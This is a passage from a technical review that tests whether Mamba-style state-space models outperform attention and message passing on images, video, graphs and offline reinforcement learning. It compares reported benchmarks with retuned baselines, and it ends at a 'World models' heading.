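In *MambaVision*, Hatamizadeh and Kautz (2024) claimed that NVIDIA's hybrid of Mamba and attention layers had the best combination of accuracy and speed on ImageNet. They also reported that attention in the final layers greatly improved the model's ability to relate distant parts of an image. Convolutions do the early processing. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), the smallest version then has six Mamba layers and six attention layers, which work on grids of only 14 × 14 and 7 × 7 patches.

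Yoshimura and colleagues kept this layout and changed only the layers that mix the patches.

| Mixing layers in the later stages | ImageNet accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 82.3% | 7,803 |
| Mamba only | 80.2% | 6,238 |
| Mamba only, with SF-Mamba's changes | 81.0% | 7,306 |
| Mamba, then attention | 82.2% | 6,979 |
| Mamba, then attention, with SF-Mamba's changes | 82.5% | 7,600 |

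MambaVision would have been faster and just as accurate with no Mamba layers, so its speed comes from the rest of its design. With SF-Mamba's changes, the hybrid is 0.2 points more accurate than the attention version and 3% slower. The attention version also has about 8% more parameters, which slightly favors the hybrid, but the difference is too small to show much. Scanning in both directions, as Vim does, raised accuracy by 1.5 points in the Mamba-only model but only 0.2 in the hybrid, probably because the attention layers already carry information backwards.

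Yoshimura and colleagues believe that MambaVision's published operation counts for larger images left out the attention layers by mistake. By their count, its largest version needs 3 trillion operations per COCO image, about three times as many as Swin. With a stronger detection system than Yu and Wang's, the smallest version processed 19.4 images per second and scored 51.1 on COCO, while ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional model, processed 32.1 and scored 50.4. SF-Mamba processed 27.8 images per second, partly by removing unnecessary padding around the images, and scored 51.0. At the largest size, SF-Mamba and ConvNeXt were almost identical in speed (26.8 and 26.0 images per second) and score (52.8 and 52.7).

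*A2Mamba* (2025), which proposes a rival hybrid, also describes MambaVision as efficient but less accurate than the most advanced vision models.

### Very large images

Linear cost should matter most for much larger images. Yoshimura and colleagues timed the smallest models on square images up to 3,584 pixels wide, processing one image at a time. The table shows images per second.

| Model | 224 pixels (196 patches) | 896 pixels (3,136) | 1,792 pixels (12,544) | 3,584 pixels (50,176) |
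|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 62 | 62 | 24 | 5 |
| FasterViT, convolution and attention | 44 | 43 | 43 | 12 |
| MambaVision | 119 | 120 | 48 | 5 |
| SF-Mamba, full attention | 126 | 125 | 54 | 6 |
| SF-Mamba, attention in windows | same as above | 120 | 89 | 26 |

The last version computes attention only within windows and lets the Mamba layers read the whole image. At the two largest sizes it was about twice as fast as FasterViT, the best model without an SSM in this test. When the models processed 32 images at a time, however, its lead at 1,792 pixels shrank to 105 images per second against FasterViT's 99. At 3,584 pixels FasterViT ran out of memory, while SF-Mamba processed 27 images per second.

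These are the strongest measured gains for Mamba on still images, but they are only gains in speed, since Yoshimura and colleagues did not report accuracy at these sizes. The test also did not include a version with windowed attention in place of the Mamba layers, so part of the gain may come from the windows. In a related experiment on ordinary detection and pixel-labelling images, confining the Mamba layers to windows as well lowered scores by only 0.2 points on each task, so their ability to read the whole image helped little at those sizes.

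### Supplying images to a language model

Models that answer questions about images usually combine a vision model, which turns the image into tokens, with a language model that reads them. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, changed only the vision model and kept the same 7-billion-parameter language model throughout. Every vision model had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs at 224 pixels and supplied 196 tokens per image. They tested the combined models on answering questions about an image and locating an object from a description.

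| Vision model | Type | Parameters | Answering questions | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | SSM and convolution | 30M | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| MambaVision-T | Hybrid | 32M | 54.4 | 21.0 |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 22M | 57.3 | 17.8 |
| MaxViT-T | Convolution and attention | 31M | 58.8 | 15.8 |

This is VMamba's largest advantage in any of the vision studies. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla suggest that scanning along rows and columns builds spatial position into the network, whereas a Transformer that learns only to classify can discard it. Convolutions also preserve position, but MaxViT has them and did worst at locating objects. Replacing VMamba with MambaOut would test the scan better, but the study did not do this.

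VMamba's advantage shrank when the Transformers had more suitable training. After learning to detect objects, a 111-million-parameter Transformer scored 43.7 at locating objects and a 50-million-parameter VMamba scored 47.9. With a larger module connecting it to the language model, a 662-million-parameter Transformer reached 47.4. The VMamba had far fewer parameters, though the language model accounts for most of each system's total. VMamba's results were also unstable. Two of the three detection-trained VMambas scored only about 15 until the researchers switched to square images.

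Most of today's systems use vision models trained on captioned or unlabelled images, and Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla note that comparable SSMs are not available. An early comparison with unlabelled images, by Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, favours attention, which distinguished objects from their background most clearly. Mamba showed similar patterns with more noise, and linear attention often failed to focus on the important parts.

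### Video

An hour of video gives a model far more tokens than a photograph, about 700,000 at one frame per second and 196 tokens per frame. That is nearly 30 times the 6D threshold for a language model with D = 4,096. The frames also have a natural order, so a recurrent layer suits video better than photographs.

*Vamba* (Ren, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a hybrid model that uses Mamba-2 layers to process video tokens. On a single accelerator it could handle more than 1,024 frames of 640 × 360 pixels, while Transformer-based models could handle 256. It used at least 50% less memory on long videos and trained nearly twice as fast per step. On LVBench, a test of understanding hour-long videos, its accuracy was 4.3% higher than that of earlier models designed to use less computation. The memory and speed gains were measured rather than estimated from operation counts, but the accuracy comparison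 was not with an otherwise identical Transformer.

Hybrids also seem to scale better than pure Mamba models. *VideoMAP* (2025) reports that larger versions of VideoMamba, a pure Mamba model, overfitted, fitting their training videos too closely to do well on new ones. Adding one Transformer layer after every four Mamba layers made the model easier to scale up.

*TimeViper* (2025) describes a hybrid model that can process more than 10,000 frames, with results competitive with the best models of the time. Besides the linear cost of its Mamba layers, the model relies on shortening its input. As the video passes through the layers, its information moves into the tokens of the user's question, so the model can compress the video tokens into the question tokens and stop processing the video separately. A Transformer could shorten its input in a similar way, so it is hard to tell how much of the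 frame count depends on the Mamba layers.

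## Do the results carry over to graphs?

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the papers and references of a citation network. Graph models predict properties of nodes, possible edges or whole graphs. The running time of standard graph models already grows linearly with the size of the graph, so an SSM can save less time here than it does on long text. An SSM also has to read the nodes one after another, although they have no natural order.

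### Message passing and attention

Most graph networks use message passing. In each layer, every node collects the vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own. In GCN, one of the simplest versions, the new vector of node v is

h_v = σ( Σ h_u W / √(d_u d_v) )

The sum runs over v and its neighbours, d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, W is a learned matrix and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each edge carries one message in each direction, so the work grows with the number of edges. The peptides (short protein chains) in a popular benchmark average 151 nodes and 307 messages per layer, whereas covering all pairs of nodes would take about 22,800 comparisons.

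Message passing has limited reach because information moves only one edge per layer. In these peptides, the two most distant atoms are 57 edges apart on average, according to statistics in *Non-backtracking Graph Neural Networks* (2023). Adding layers extends this reach but makes the vectors of different nodes more and more alike (over-smoothing). It also forces messages from many distant nodes through a few vectors of fixed size (over-squashing), much as a recurrent model has to fit a long text into its state.

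Graph Transformers let every node attend to every other node. Attention ignores the edges, so these models add a positional encoding that describes each node's place in the graph, and many also run message passing alongside. GraphGPS is a widely used framework that combines attention and message passing in every layer. An SSM can replace the attention, whose compute grows quadratically with the number of nodes. To be worth using, the SSM has to use less compute than attention and be more accurate than message passing alone.

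### Making an order

A molecule's ten atoms can be listed in 3.6 million orders, all describing the same molecule. Message passing and attention give the same result for every order because they add up contributions, and a sum doesn't depend on order. The result of a recurrence can change with the order. Suppose a state starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each value it reads. If two nodes hold the values 8 and 0, reading the 8 first leaves the state at 2, and reading the 0 first leaves it at 4.

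*Graph-Mamba* (Wang, Tsepa and colleagues, 2024) replaces the attention in GPS with a Mamba layer and keeps the message passing. It sorts the nodes by degree (number of neighbours) and puts the best-connected last, so that they receive information from nearly the whole graph. Nodes of equal degree get a new random order at each training step. In their tests, Wang and colleagues ran the layer in five random orders at prediction time and averaged the outputs.

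The shuffling mattered far more than the sorting.

| Training method | Peptides-func | PascalVOC-SP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Random order, averaged over five runs | 68.2 | 41.9 |
| Sorted by degree, ties in random order, averaged | 68.3 | 43.1 |

The paper's main results with the same recommended recipe are 67.4 and 41.9, lower than in this test, so the gain from sorting is no larger than the variation between runs. The model mostly benefited from learning to ignore the order. Sorting by degree also gives little information about a peptide, because most atoms have one, two or three neighbours and random tie-breaking determines nearly all of the order.

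*Graph Mamba* (Behrouz and Hashemi, 2024) gets an order from each node's neighbourhood. Its Graph Mamba Networks (GMN) start several random walks at a node and treat the set of nodes visited as one token, repeating this for every walk length from m steps down to zero. Each node then has its own short sequence, which runs from its widest surroundings to the node itself, and a Mamba layer reads it in both directions. This order is meaningful because each step moves closer to the node. But the last layers still read all the nodes of the graph as one sequence, again in both directions, so the ordering problem returns there. When m is zero, the first layers have nothing to read, and GMN sorts the nodes by degree, as Graph-Mamba does.

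On three node-labelling datasets, removing GMN's backward scan lowered its scores by 4 to 5 points, more than any other single change did. Sorting nodes by PageRank, another measure of a node's importance, instead of by degree lowered them by 1 to 2 points, so node order affects the predictions even with two scans.

Because the output depends on node order, the same molecule can get two different predictions if its atoms are listed differently. Averaging over five orders reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, and it requires five times the computation in the Mamba layers at prediction time. Sorting can also put neighbours far apart in the sequence. In a citation network of 169,000 papers, a paper with a single link and the famous paper it cites could be more than 100,000 steps apart. Images have a milder form of this problem, because a row-by-row scan separates neighbours by a fixed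 distance.

### The first scores and the retuned baselines

Both teams tested their models on the Long Range Graph Benchmark (LRGB), which *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (2022) introduced as a set of tasks that depend on distant nodes. In Peptides-func, the model predicts which of ten functions a peptide has, and in Peptides-struct it predicts 11 structural properties. PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP divide photographs into superpixels, small patches of similar pixels, and the model predicts which object each one belongs to. In PCQM-Contact, it predicts which atoms are far apart in the graph but close together in space.

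Wang and colleagues reported that Graph-Mamba scored 41.9 on PascalVOC-SP, compared with about 37 for GPS with full attention and 28.7 for GatedGCN, the message-passing network that Graph-Mamba contains. Behrouz and Hashemi reported 43.9 for GMN. They also tested GMN without message passing or positional encodings, the version closest to a pure SSM. It scored 41.7 on PascalVOC-SP and 68.6 on Peptides-func, and they concluded that neither attention nor complex message passing is necessary for good results.

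Both papers used the 2022 scores as baselines, which were already out of date. Five months earlier, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023), in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, had retuned three message-passing networks and GPS within the benchmark's limit of 500,000 parameters. Behrouz and Hashemi cite that study but compare GMN with the older scores. Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, went further by treating six common techniques, such as residual connections, feed-forward blocks and a positional encoding, as options to tune in each network. Lower is better for the error on Peptides-struct, and higher is better for all other scores.

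| Model | Type | Peptides-func | Peptides-struct (error) | PascalVOC-SP | COCO-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, 2022 | Message passing | 59.3 | 0.350 | 12.7 | 8.4 |
| GCN, Tönshoff and colleagues | Message passing | 68.6 | 0.246 | 20.8 | 13.4 |
| GCN, Luo and colleagues | Message passing | 72.6 | 0.242 | 33.6 | 27.3 |
| GatedGCN, 2022 | Message passing | 60.7 | 0.336 | 28.7 | 26.4 |
| GatedGCN, Tönshoff and colleagues | Message passing | 67.7 | 0.248 | 38.8 | 29.2 |
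| GatedGCN, Luo and colleagues | Message passing | 70.1 | 0.243 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| GPS, 2022 | Attention and message passing | 65.4 | 0.250 | 37.5 | 34.1 |
| GPS, Tönshoff and colleagues | Attention and message passing | 65.3 | 0.251 | 44.4 | 38.8 |
| Graph-Mamba | SSM and message passing | 67.4 | 0.248 | 41.9 | 39.6 |
| GMN | SSM and message passing | 70.7 | 0.247 | 43.9 | 39.7 |

On the peptide datasets, the message-passing networks overtook GPS after basic tuning, and the retuned GCN of Luo and colleagues beat both graph SSMs. The 2022 networks had trailed because they used a single linear step to turn their final vectors into a prediction. Replacing that step with a two-layer network closed almost the whole gap on Peptides-struct.

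On the superpixels, part of the early gap arose because nearly everyone had fed the networks unscaled features, which differ in size by orders of magnitude. Scaling them helped both GPS and message passing, and GPS kept a clear lead over GatedGCN. After tuning, GPS also matched the graph SSMs to within the variation between runs. The graph SSMs might also improve with equally thorough tuning, so how they compare with GPS is uncertain.

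Tönshoff and colleagues found a different kind of error in PCQM-Contact. The benchmark's code counted other correct answers as wrong candidates when it ranked a prediction. Removing those answers raised the scores of the same predictions by about 3 points. Also removing pairs of an atom with itself added about 10 more points and changed which model came first.

GatedGCN is the most direct check on Graph-Mamba because, apart from differences in tuning, it is Graph-Mamba without the Mamba layer. Luo and colleagues' retuned version scored higher than Graph-Mamba on three of the four tasks in the table and 1.6 points lower on COCO-SP. It also scored higher on MalNet-Tiny, a set of program graphs averaging 1,410 nodes (94.6% against 93.4%). On graphs made from CIFAR10 images, retuning raised GatedGCN's score from 67.3% to 77.2%, above Graph-Mamba (73.7%) and GMN (74.6%). Another graph SSM, GSSC,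 scored 45.6 on PascalVOC-SP, the highest in the comparison by Luo and colleagues.

### The same story for labelling nodes

Behrouz and Hashemi also claimed good results on heterophilic graphs, in which connected nodes often belong to different classes. Message passing, which combines neighbours' vectors, seems poorly suited to such graphs, and GMN beat its published scores. In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, published months later, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) retuned GCN and two similar networks on 18 node-labelling datasets. They did not test GMN, but four of their datasets also appear in Behrouz and Hashemi's paper.

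| Dataset | GCN, earlier score | GCN, retuned | GMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire (words in an encyclopedia article) | 73.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 |
| Amazon-Ratings (products bought together) | 48.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Minesweeper (cells of a grid) | 89.8 | 97.9 | 91.0 |
| Citation network of 169,000 papers | 71.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 |

GMN outscores GCN only on Amazon-Ratings, where the other two retuned networks beat GMN with 55.4 and 55.5. Most of GCN's gain on Roman-Empire came from residual connections, since its score fell back to 74.8 without them. Residual connections also accounted for the apparent benefit of Mamba layers in medical scans.

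The retuned networks ranked first on 17 of the 18 datasets, ahead of Graph Transformers that Luo and colleagues had retrained with the same range of settings. The comparison with Graph Transformers is therefore fairer than the one with GMN, whose scores come from the original GMN paper.

### Do the benchmarks need distant information?

Message passing may do well on LRGB because the tasks require little long-range information, as was true of several Long Range Arena tasks. The networks that Luo and colleagues tuned for whole-graph tasks had 3 to 20 layers, too few to carry a message across a typical peptide. Messages don't need to travel that far, because the model averages the vectors of all nodes before predicting a property of the whole graph. If local groups of atoms largely determine that property, the average contains the information needed to predict it. This would also explain why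 a better final step helped so much.

For the tasks where the gap closed, Tönshoff and colleagues left open whether the tasks can be solved without distant information or Graph Transformers are no better than message passing at using it. The superpixel tasks, where the gap remained, are better candidates for real long-range benefits.

Researchers have since tried to measure range directly. In *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) argue that a high score on LRGB is not a sound test of range, and propose a formal measure of how far apart the interacting nodes are. *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2025) introduced ECHO, whose tasks include finding shortest paths and predicting how charge spreads through a molecule. The tasks require information to travel 17 to 40 edges, so a network with a shorter reach must fail on part of the task.

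LRIM, a benchmark from 2026, is built so that labels depend on distant nodes. Its graphs are square grids of magnetic spins, in which every spin interacts with every other, more weakly at greater distances. The correct label of each node depends on all the others by a known amount. *Spectral Limits of Polynomial Graph Filters on the Long-Range Ising Model Benchmark* (2026) found that a filter with the same mathematical form as the true answer had an error 52 times lower than the best published graph network. That form gives the filter an unfair advantage, but the result shows how much graph networks could still improve.

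LRIM would be a hard test for Graph-Mamba. The grid wraps around at its edges, so every node has exactly four neighbours and sorting by degree gives no order. The task is also hard for message passing, because opposite nodes are 32 steps apart in a grid of 1,024 nodes and 256 steps apart in the largest grid, which has 65,536. At that size, comparing all pairs of nodes requires over four billion operations per layer, so a linear-time model that could do the task would save a lot of computation.

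### Recurrence without an order

A newer design avoids the ordering problem by running the recurrence over rounds of message passing instead of over nodes. Ceni, Gravina and colleagues (2025), in *Message-Passing State-Space Models*, give every node its own state and update all the states together:

Xₜ₊₁ = A Xₜ W + Uₜ₊₁ B

Each row of X is one node's state, and U contains the nodes' input features, which stay the same at every step if the graph doesn't change. The matrix A encodes the edges, scaled as in GCN, so multiplying by it sends each node's state to its neighbours. W and B are learned. After k steps, a node has received information from up to k edges away, and the model applies a nonlinear network only after the last step. Listing the nodes in a different order only reorders the rows.

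Because the update is linear, the influence of node j on node i after t steps is exactly the (i, j) entry of Aᵗ, multiplied by the t-th power of W. The largest eigenvalue of A is 1, so repeated multiplication neither blows the signal up nor wipes it out. After many steps, the entry approaches

√((1 + dᵢ)(1 + dⱼ)) / (|V| + 2|E|)

where dᵢ and dⱼ are here the plain numbers of neighbours, |V| is the number of nodes and |E| the number of edges. For two atoms with two neighbours each in an average peptide, this is 3/458, or about 0.7%. Distance has dropped out of the formula, so far-off nodes still count. But the signals of all nodes with equal degree also arrive at equal strength, which is over-smoothing again. Feeding in the original features at each step helps to preserve local detail.

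Ceni and colleagues report that the model matched or beat the best alternatives on 15 benchmarks, and that computing the linear steps all at once made it up to 1,000 times as fast as a standard GCN. The update is not selective, though, and with a single step the model reduces to a GCN layer with a residual connection. Its success supports using linear recurrence to improve message passing, which is a different claim from Graph-Mamba's. *Mamba-Based Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) criticizes earlier models for merely combining separate Mamba and GCN modules, and tries to build Mamba's selection into the graph convolution itself.

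### How much do graph SSMs save?

Wang and colleagues found that Graph-Mamba used 74% less memory and 66% fewer operations than GPS with full attention when training on Peptides-func. On MalNet-Tiny, attention ran out of memory on graphs of fewer than 700 nodes with 16 graphs per batch, while Graph-Mamba trained on graphs twice as large in batches of up to 256. These figures cover only training, which uses one random order per step. They exclude the extra computation needed to average over several orders at prediction time.

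Behrouz and Hashemi's measurements also include a message-passing network. Times are seconds per pass through the training data.

| Model | Type | Citation network: time | Citation network: memory | MalNet-Tiny: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN | Message passing | 0.68 | 11.1 GB | 10.3 |
| GPS | Attention and message passing | out of memory | out of memory | 149.0 |
| Exphormer | Sparse attention | 1.97 | 36.2 GB | 57.2 |
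| GPS with Mamba | SSM and message passing | 1.18 | 5.0 GB | 36.1 |
| GMN | SSM and message passing | 1.30 | 3.9 GB | 41.0 |

They call their models the most efficient, and on the citation network their models did use the least memory. But GatedGCN was about twice as fast there and four times as fast on MalNet-Tiny. GatedGCN probably uses so much memory because it stores a vector for every edge, and the citation network has seven times as many edges as nodes.

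On small graphs, even full attention takes little time. Luo and colleagues found that their GCN and GPS each took six seconds per pass through Peptides-func. On MalNet-Tiny, where the graphs are about nine times as large, GCN took 6 seconds and GPS took 46. Some positional encodings also take quadratic time to compute, which can cancel the benefit of a linear model on very large graphs. GMN can run without them, but it loses about 1 to 2 points on the three node-labelling datasets.

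Attention on graphs now takes less computation too. *NearFormer* (2026) uses sparse attention whose size grows linearly with the graph, and its tests include LRGB, LRIM and ECHO. The case for graph SSMs is therefore strong against full attention on graphs of a thousand nodes or more, but much weaker against sparse attention or message passing. Graph SSMs have not been accurate enough to justify taking more time than a well-tuned message-passing network, except perhaps on the superpixel tasks. A convincing test would train the retuned GatedGCN with and without a Mamba layer, tuning both equally, on tasks such as LRIM where distant nodes are sure to matter.

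## Do the results carry over to decision-making?

A robot, or a program that plays a video game, observes and acts in turn, so its history is a sequence. Reinforcement learning trains such agents to collect reward, a number that the environment returns after each action. An agent's history can run to thousands of steps, which should suit a recurrent model such as Mamba, but most comparisons of Mamba with Transformers have used tasks in which the agent needs very little of its history.

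### Choosing actions by sequence prediction

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without acting in the environment itself. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) treats this as sequence prediction. Each time step supplies three tokens: the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards still to come in that episode), the state observed, and the action taken. A Transformer learns to predict each recorded action from the tokens before it.

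An operator sets a high target return, and the model produces the action that would probably appear in a recording with that return. The software then subtracts each reward from the target. If the target is 3,600 and the first action earns 3, the next return token is 3,597.

On the standard locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies run or hop forwards, Chen and colleagues gave the model only the last 20 steps, or 60 tokens. Each token's vector had 128 numbers, so comparing tokens would take more arithmetic than the rest of a layer only beyond about 768 tokens. At 60 tokens, a linear design can save at most about 7% of a layer's arithmetic. On Atari video games, the window was 30 or 50 steps, which raises the maximum saving to 10% to 16%. A full locomotion episode of 1,000 steps would give 3,000 tokens, but the model's input doesn't go that far back.

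A model rarely needs to remember past steps in locomotion tasks, because the present state contains nearly everything that affects what happens next. History helps more on Atari, where cutting the Decision Transformer's window to one step lowered its Breakout score from 267.5 to 73.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer window reveals which of the recorded players the model is imitating.

### Three models called Decision Mamba

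Most of these studies use D4RL, a collection of recorded episodes. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, normalise an agent's return as

100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. On the Hopper task, random actions earn a return of −20.3 and the expert earns 3,234.3, so a return of 1,607 scores 50. Each of the three locomotion tasks has three datasets. "Medium" comes from a policy about a third as good as the expert, "medium-replay" comes from the training history of such a policy, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert episodes.

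In 2024, three groups published different models named Decision Mamba. Ota (2024) made the simplest change, replacing the Decision Transformer's attention with Mamba and keeping the rest. Over five random seeds, the Mamba version scored higher on six of the nine datasets. Most of its lead came from medium Hopper, where it scored 83.5 with a spread of 12.5 and the Transformer scored 68.4. On the other eight datasets, it led by an average of 0.7 points. On four Atari games, over three seeds, it scored higher only on Qbert. Its score on Pong was 63.2 with a spread of 102.1, so little can be concluded from the average.

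Ota also found that the replacement saved no time, because these tasks constantly pass data between the processor running the simulation and the accelerator running the model.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in their own *Decision Mamba*, made a cleaner comparison by running Algorithm Distillation with a Transformer and with Mamba under the same settings, using ten seeds. Algorithm Distillation is a form of in-context learning in which the model reads several past episodes, ordered from worst to best, and improves by trial and error. The Transformer scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. Its largest leads were on medium-replay data, at 89.2 against 70.9 on Walker and 91.3 against 82.7 on Hopper. The standard errors were at most 1.4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain those gaps. Mamba took 18% to 23% less time to train.

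Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to attention's ability to compare states directly, but they did not test this explanation. It fits the recall failures of pure state space models on text, since learning from old episodes requires finding the relevant moments in them.

They then built a hybrid in which Mamba produces a sub-goal from a condensed history, with one entry for every 10 to 20 steps, and a Transformer picks the actions from that sub-goal and the most recent steps. The hybrid averaged 87.5 on D4RL and ran 28 times as fast as the Transformer-based methods on long navigation tasks.

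Much of that speed probably comes from condensing the history. With one entry for every ten steps, a history of 10,000 steps shrinks from 40,000 tokens to 3,000, which would cut a Transformer's comparisons by a factor of almost 180. The baselines do not include a Transformer that reads the same condensed history, which would be the fair comparison.

The third *Decision Mamba* (Lv, Deng and colleagues, 2024) added a second, finer scan within each step and a training method that gradually mixes the model's own earlier predictions into the recorded actions. The mixing keeps the model from copying mistakes in poor recordings. The model averaged 83.2 over four seeds, with a spread of 0.8, against 75.8 for the Decision Transformer. Without the training method it fell to 77.2, so about four fifths of the lead depended on a technique that is unrelated to recurrence and might also help a Transformer.

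The table compares averages over the nine D4RL datasets and includes a fourth study, *Is Mamba Compatible with Trajectory Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The averages for Ota and for Huang and colleagues come from their scores on individual datasets. Huang and colleagues' published averages, 77.0 and 82.8, do not match their individual scores.

| Study | Change to the Transformer method | Mamba | Transformer | Seeds for Mamba |
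|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ota | Mamba in place of attention | 78.8 | 76.4 | 5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Mamba in place of the Transformer, several episodes as context | 77.6 | 81.8 | 10 |
| Lv and colleagues | Mamba, a finer scan and a new training method | 83.2 | 75.8 | 4 |
| Dai and colleagues | Mamba, no position encoding, best window length | 78.5 | 76.4 | 3 |

Mamba therefore matches or slightly beats the Transformer when the window is short, but does worse when the model has to learn from several earlier episodes. The short-window results may have little to do with either design. Ota's comparison includes Decision ConvFormer, which replaces attention with small convolutions over neighbouring tokens and has an average score of 82.2. As in image classification, a model that combines only neighbouring tokens does at least as well.

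### Longer windows did not help

Dai and colleagues asked whether Mamba benefits from a longer history, using two versions of it. The "Transformer-like" version processes a short window from scratch at each decision. The recurrent version trains on whole episodes and carries its state from one step to the next.

| Model | Atari, eight games | Locomotion, six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 62.2 | 63.4 |
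| Mamba, recurrent | 67.3 | 61.1 |
| Mamba, short window | 111.8 | 66.0 |

The short window outperformed recurrent use on both locomotion and Atari, and with 20 steps it was also faster and used less memory. Recurrent use became competitive only on exceptionally long sequences. Lengthening the window stopped helping on locomotion beyond a certain point and clearly hurt on Atari. Ota found mixed results. As the window grew from 10 to 60 steps, the Breakout score rose from 231.6 to 271.1, while the Qbert score fell from 56.4 to 15.7.

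To explain this, Dai and colleagues calculated how much each past token contributes to the current decision. The contribution fell roughly exponentially with distance, as expected of a state that decays at every step.

The Atari result is weak evidence against recurrence, because the recurrent model may simply have trained badly. Dai and colleagues ran it only once on each game. They used batches of 8 instead of 128 because complete Atari episodes vary from about 500 to 10,000 steps and the software has to pad the short ones. They also had to change the learning rate and reuse each batch many times.

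The short-window version's lead over the Transformer also calls for caution. Gopher, Assault and Breakout account for 93% of it. Dai and colleagues raised the target return in some games after Mamba exceeded the Decision Transformer's targets, but they quoted the Transformer's Atari scores from an earlier paper. On Qbert they used a target of 12,000, while Chen and colleagues had used 2,500.

Mamba's advantage in size is clearer, but it did not make the model faster. The figures below are for the smaller of the two locomotion configurations.

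| Measure | Decision Transformer | Mamba, short window |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 726,000 | 176,000 |
| Operations | 2.5 billion | 0.7 billion |
| Time per training step | 56 ms | 58 ms |
| Accelerator memory | 0.65 GiB | 1.0 GiB |

Nearly half of the parameter savings come from dropping the table of position vectors, which Mamba does not need. Fewer parameters could still matter on a drone with little storage, but the Mamba model used more memory in training and took slightly longer per step.

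### Memory and credit assignment

Computation that grows only linearly with sequence length could matter more where an agent has to remember something for a long time. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* that "long-term" tasks combine two separate difficulties, memory and credit assignment. Memory means using an old observation now, while credit assignment means working out which earlier action led to a later reward.

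A policy's memory length is the smallest number of recent observations and actions needed to determine its choice of action. The credit assignment length is the smallest number of future steps after which the best action has earned more reward than every alternative. If an agent receives its only reward at step 1,000, the credit assignment length is 1,000, because the first action doesn't affect the reward earned before then.

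| Task | Longest episode | Memory needed | Credit assignment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze: see a clue at the start, turn the right way at the end | 1,500 steps | Whole episode | 1 step |
| Key-to-Door: pick up a key, collect a reward at a door much later | 530 steps | Short | Whole episode |
| Locomotion with all reward at the end | 1,000 steps | 1 step | Whole episode |
| Memory Maze, 15 × 15: find objects again in a maze | 4,000 steps | Long | At most 225 steps |

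The usual Atari and locomotion tasks need little of either, which explains why short windows do well on them and why a good score there is poor evidence that an architecture can remember.

Ni and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Transformers could remember an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve credit assignment, which is working out which past actions led to a later reward. This suggests that a better sequence model mainly helps with memory.

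Chen and colleagues' experiment on Key-to-Door seems to contradict this. After training on 10,000 random episodes, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for a conventional algorithm. But a simple network that imitated only the successful episodes reached 95.1%. The return-to-go labels already mark which episodes ended well, so they provide most of the credit assignment and attention doesn't have to.

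Mamba can use the same labels. When Dai and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of an episode, their model's average on six locomotion datasets fell only from 66.0 to 64.4. They list a larger fall for the Decision Transformer, from 63.4 to 50.8, but that baseline is probably too weak, which would exaggerate Mamba's advantage. Their Decision Transformer figure for one dataset, medium-replay Hopper, is also 50.8, while Chen and colleagues measured 78.5 for the same model on the same kind of test.

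The clue in T-Maze is a single bit, which any fixed-size state can hold if the model learns not to overwrite it. When Huang and colleagues trained on T-Mazes with the context as long as the episode, a pure Mamba ran out of accelerator memory at the same length as the Transformer, about 10,000. Their hybrid reached 20,000 because its Mamba read a condensed history. As with language models, the small state saves memory when the model is in use but not during training.

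### Replacing older recurrent networks

Agents that learn by acting, instead of from recordings, have often used LSTMs or the similar GRUs for memory. The clearest advantage of SSMs in reinforcement learning is over these networks. In *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lu, Schroecker and colleagues replaced an LSTM with S5, the successor to S4 that did well on Path-X. S5 ran nearly twice as fast with the same number of parameters and got better results.

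Linear recurrences are fast because their steps can be merged. One step turns a state h into ah + b, where b depends on the input. Two steps in a row give a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results, and process 1,024 steps in ten rounds. An LSTM applies a nonlinear function at each step, so its steps do not merge and a computer has to process them one by one.

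Training data in reinforcement learning often joins several episodes into one sequence, and the agent must not carry memories from one episode into the next. Lu and colleagues changed S5 to reset its state at each boundary by setting *a* to zero at the first step of a new episode. The merging still works with this change, but S4's convolution does not allow such a reset because its weights are fixed.

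Lu and colleagues also tested in-context learning by training agents to adapt to new tasks from experience. S5 beat LSTMs on this test and adapted to control tasks it had not been trained on.

*POPGym* (Morad and colleagues, 2023) tests memory more broadly, with 15 environments in at least three difficulties and 13 memory designs as baselines. According to *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023), an agent with a GRU, an older recurrent network, did best in the original comparison. One of the hardest tasks requires the agent to repeat, at every step, an observation from up to 64 steps earlier. Its state must therefore hold a moving queue of up to 64 items, which is much harder than remembering one clue. Lu and colleagues reported strong results on the hardest version of this task, where earlier models had struggled.

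These results show that SSMs can replace LSTMs with less computation, but not that SSMs remember better than attention. In reinforcement learning, the LSTM is often the relevant comparison.

### World models

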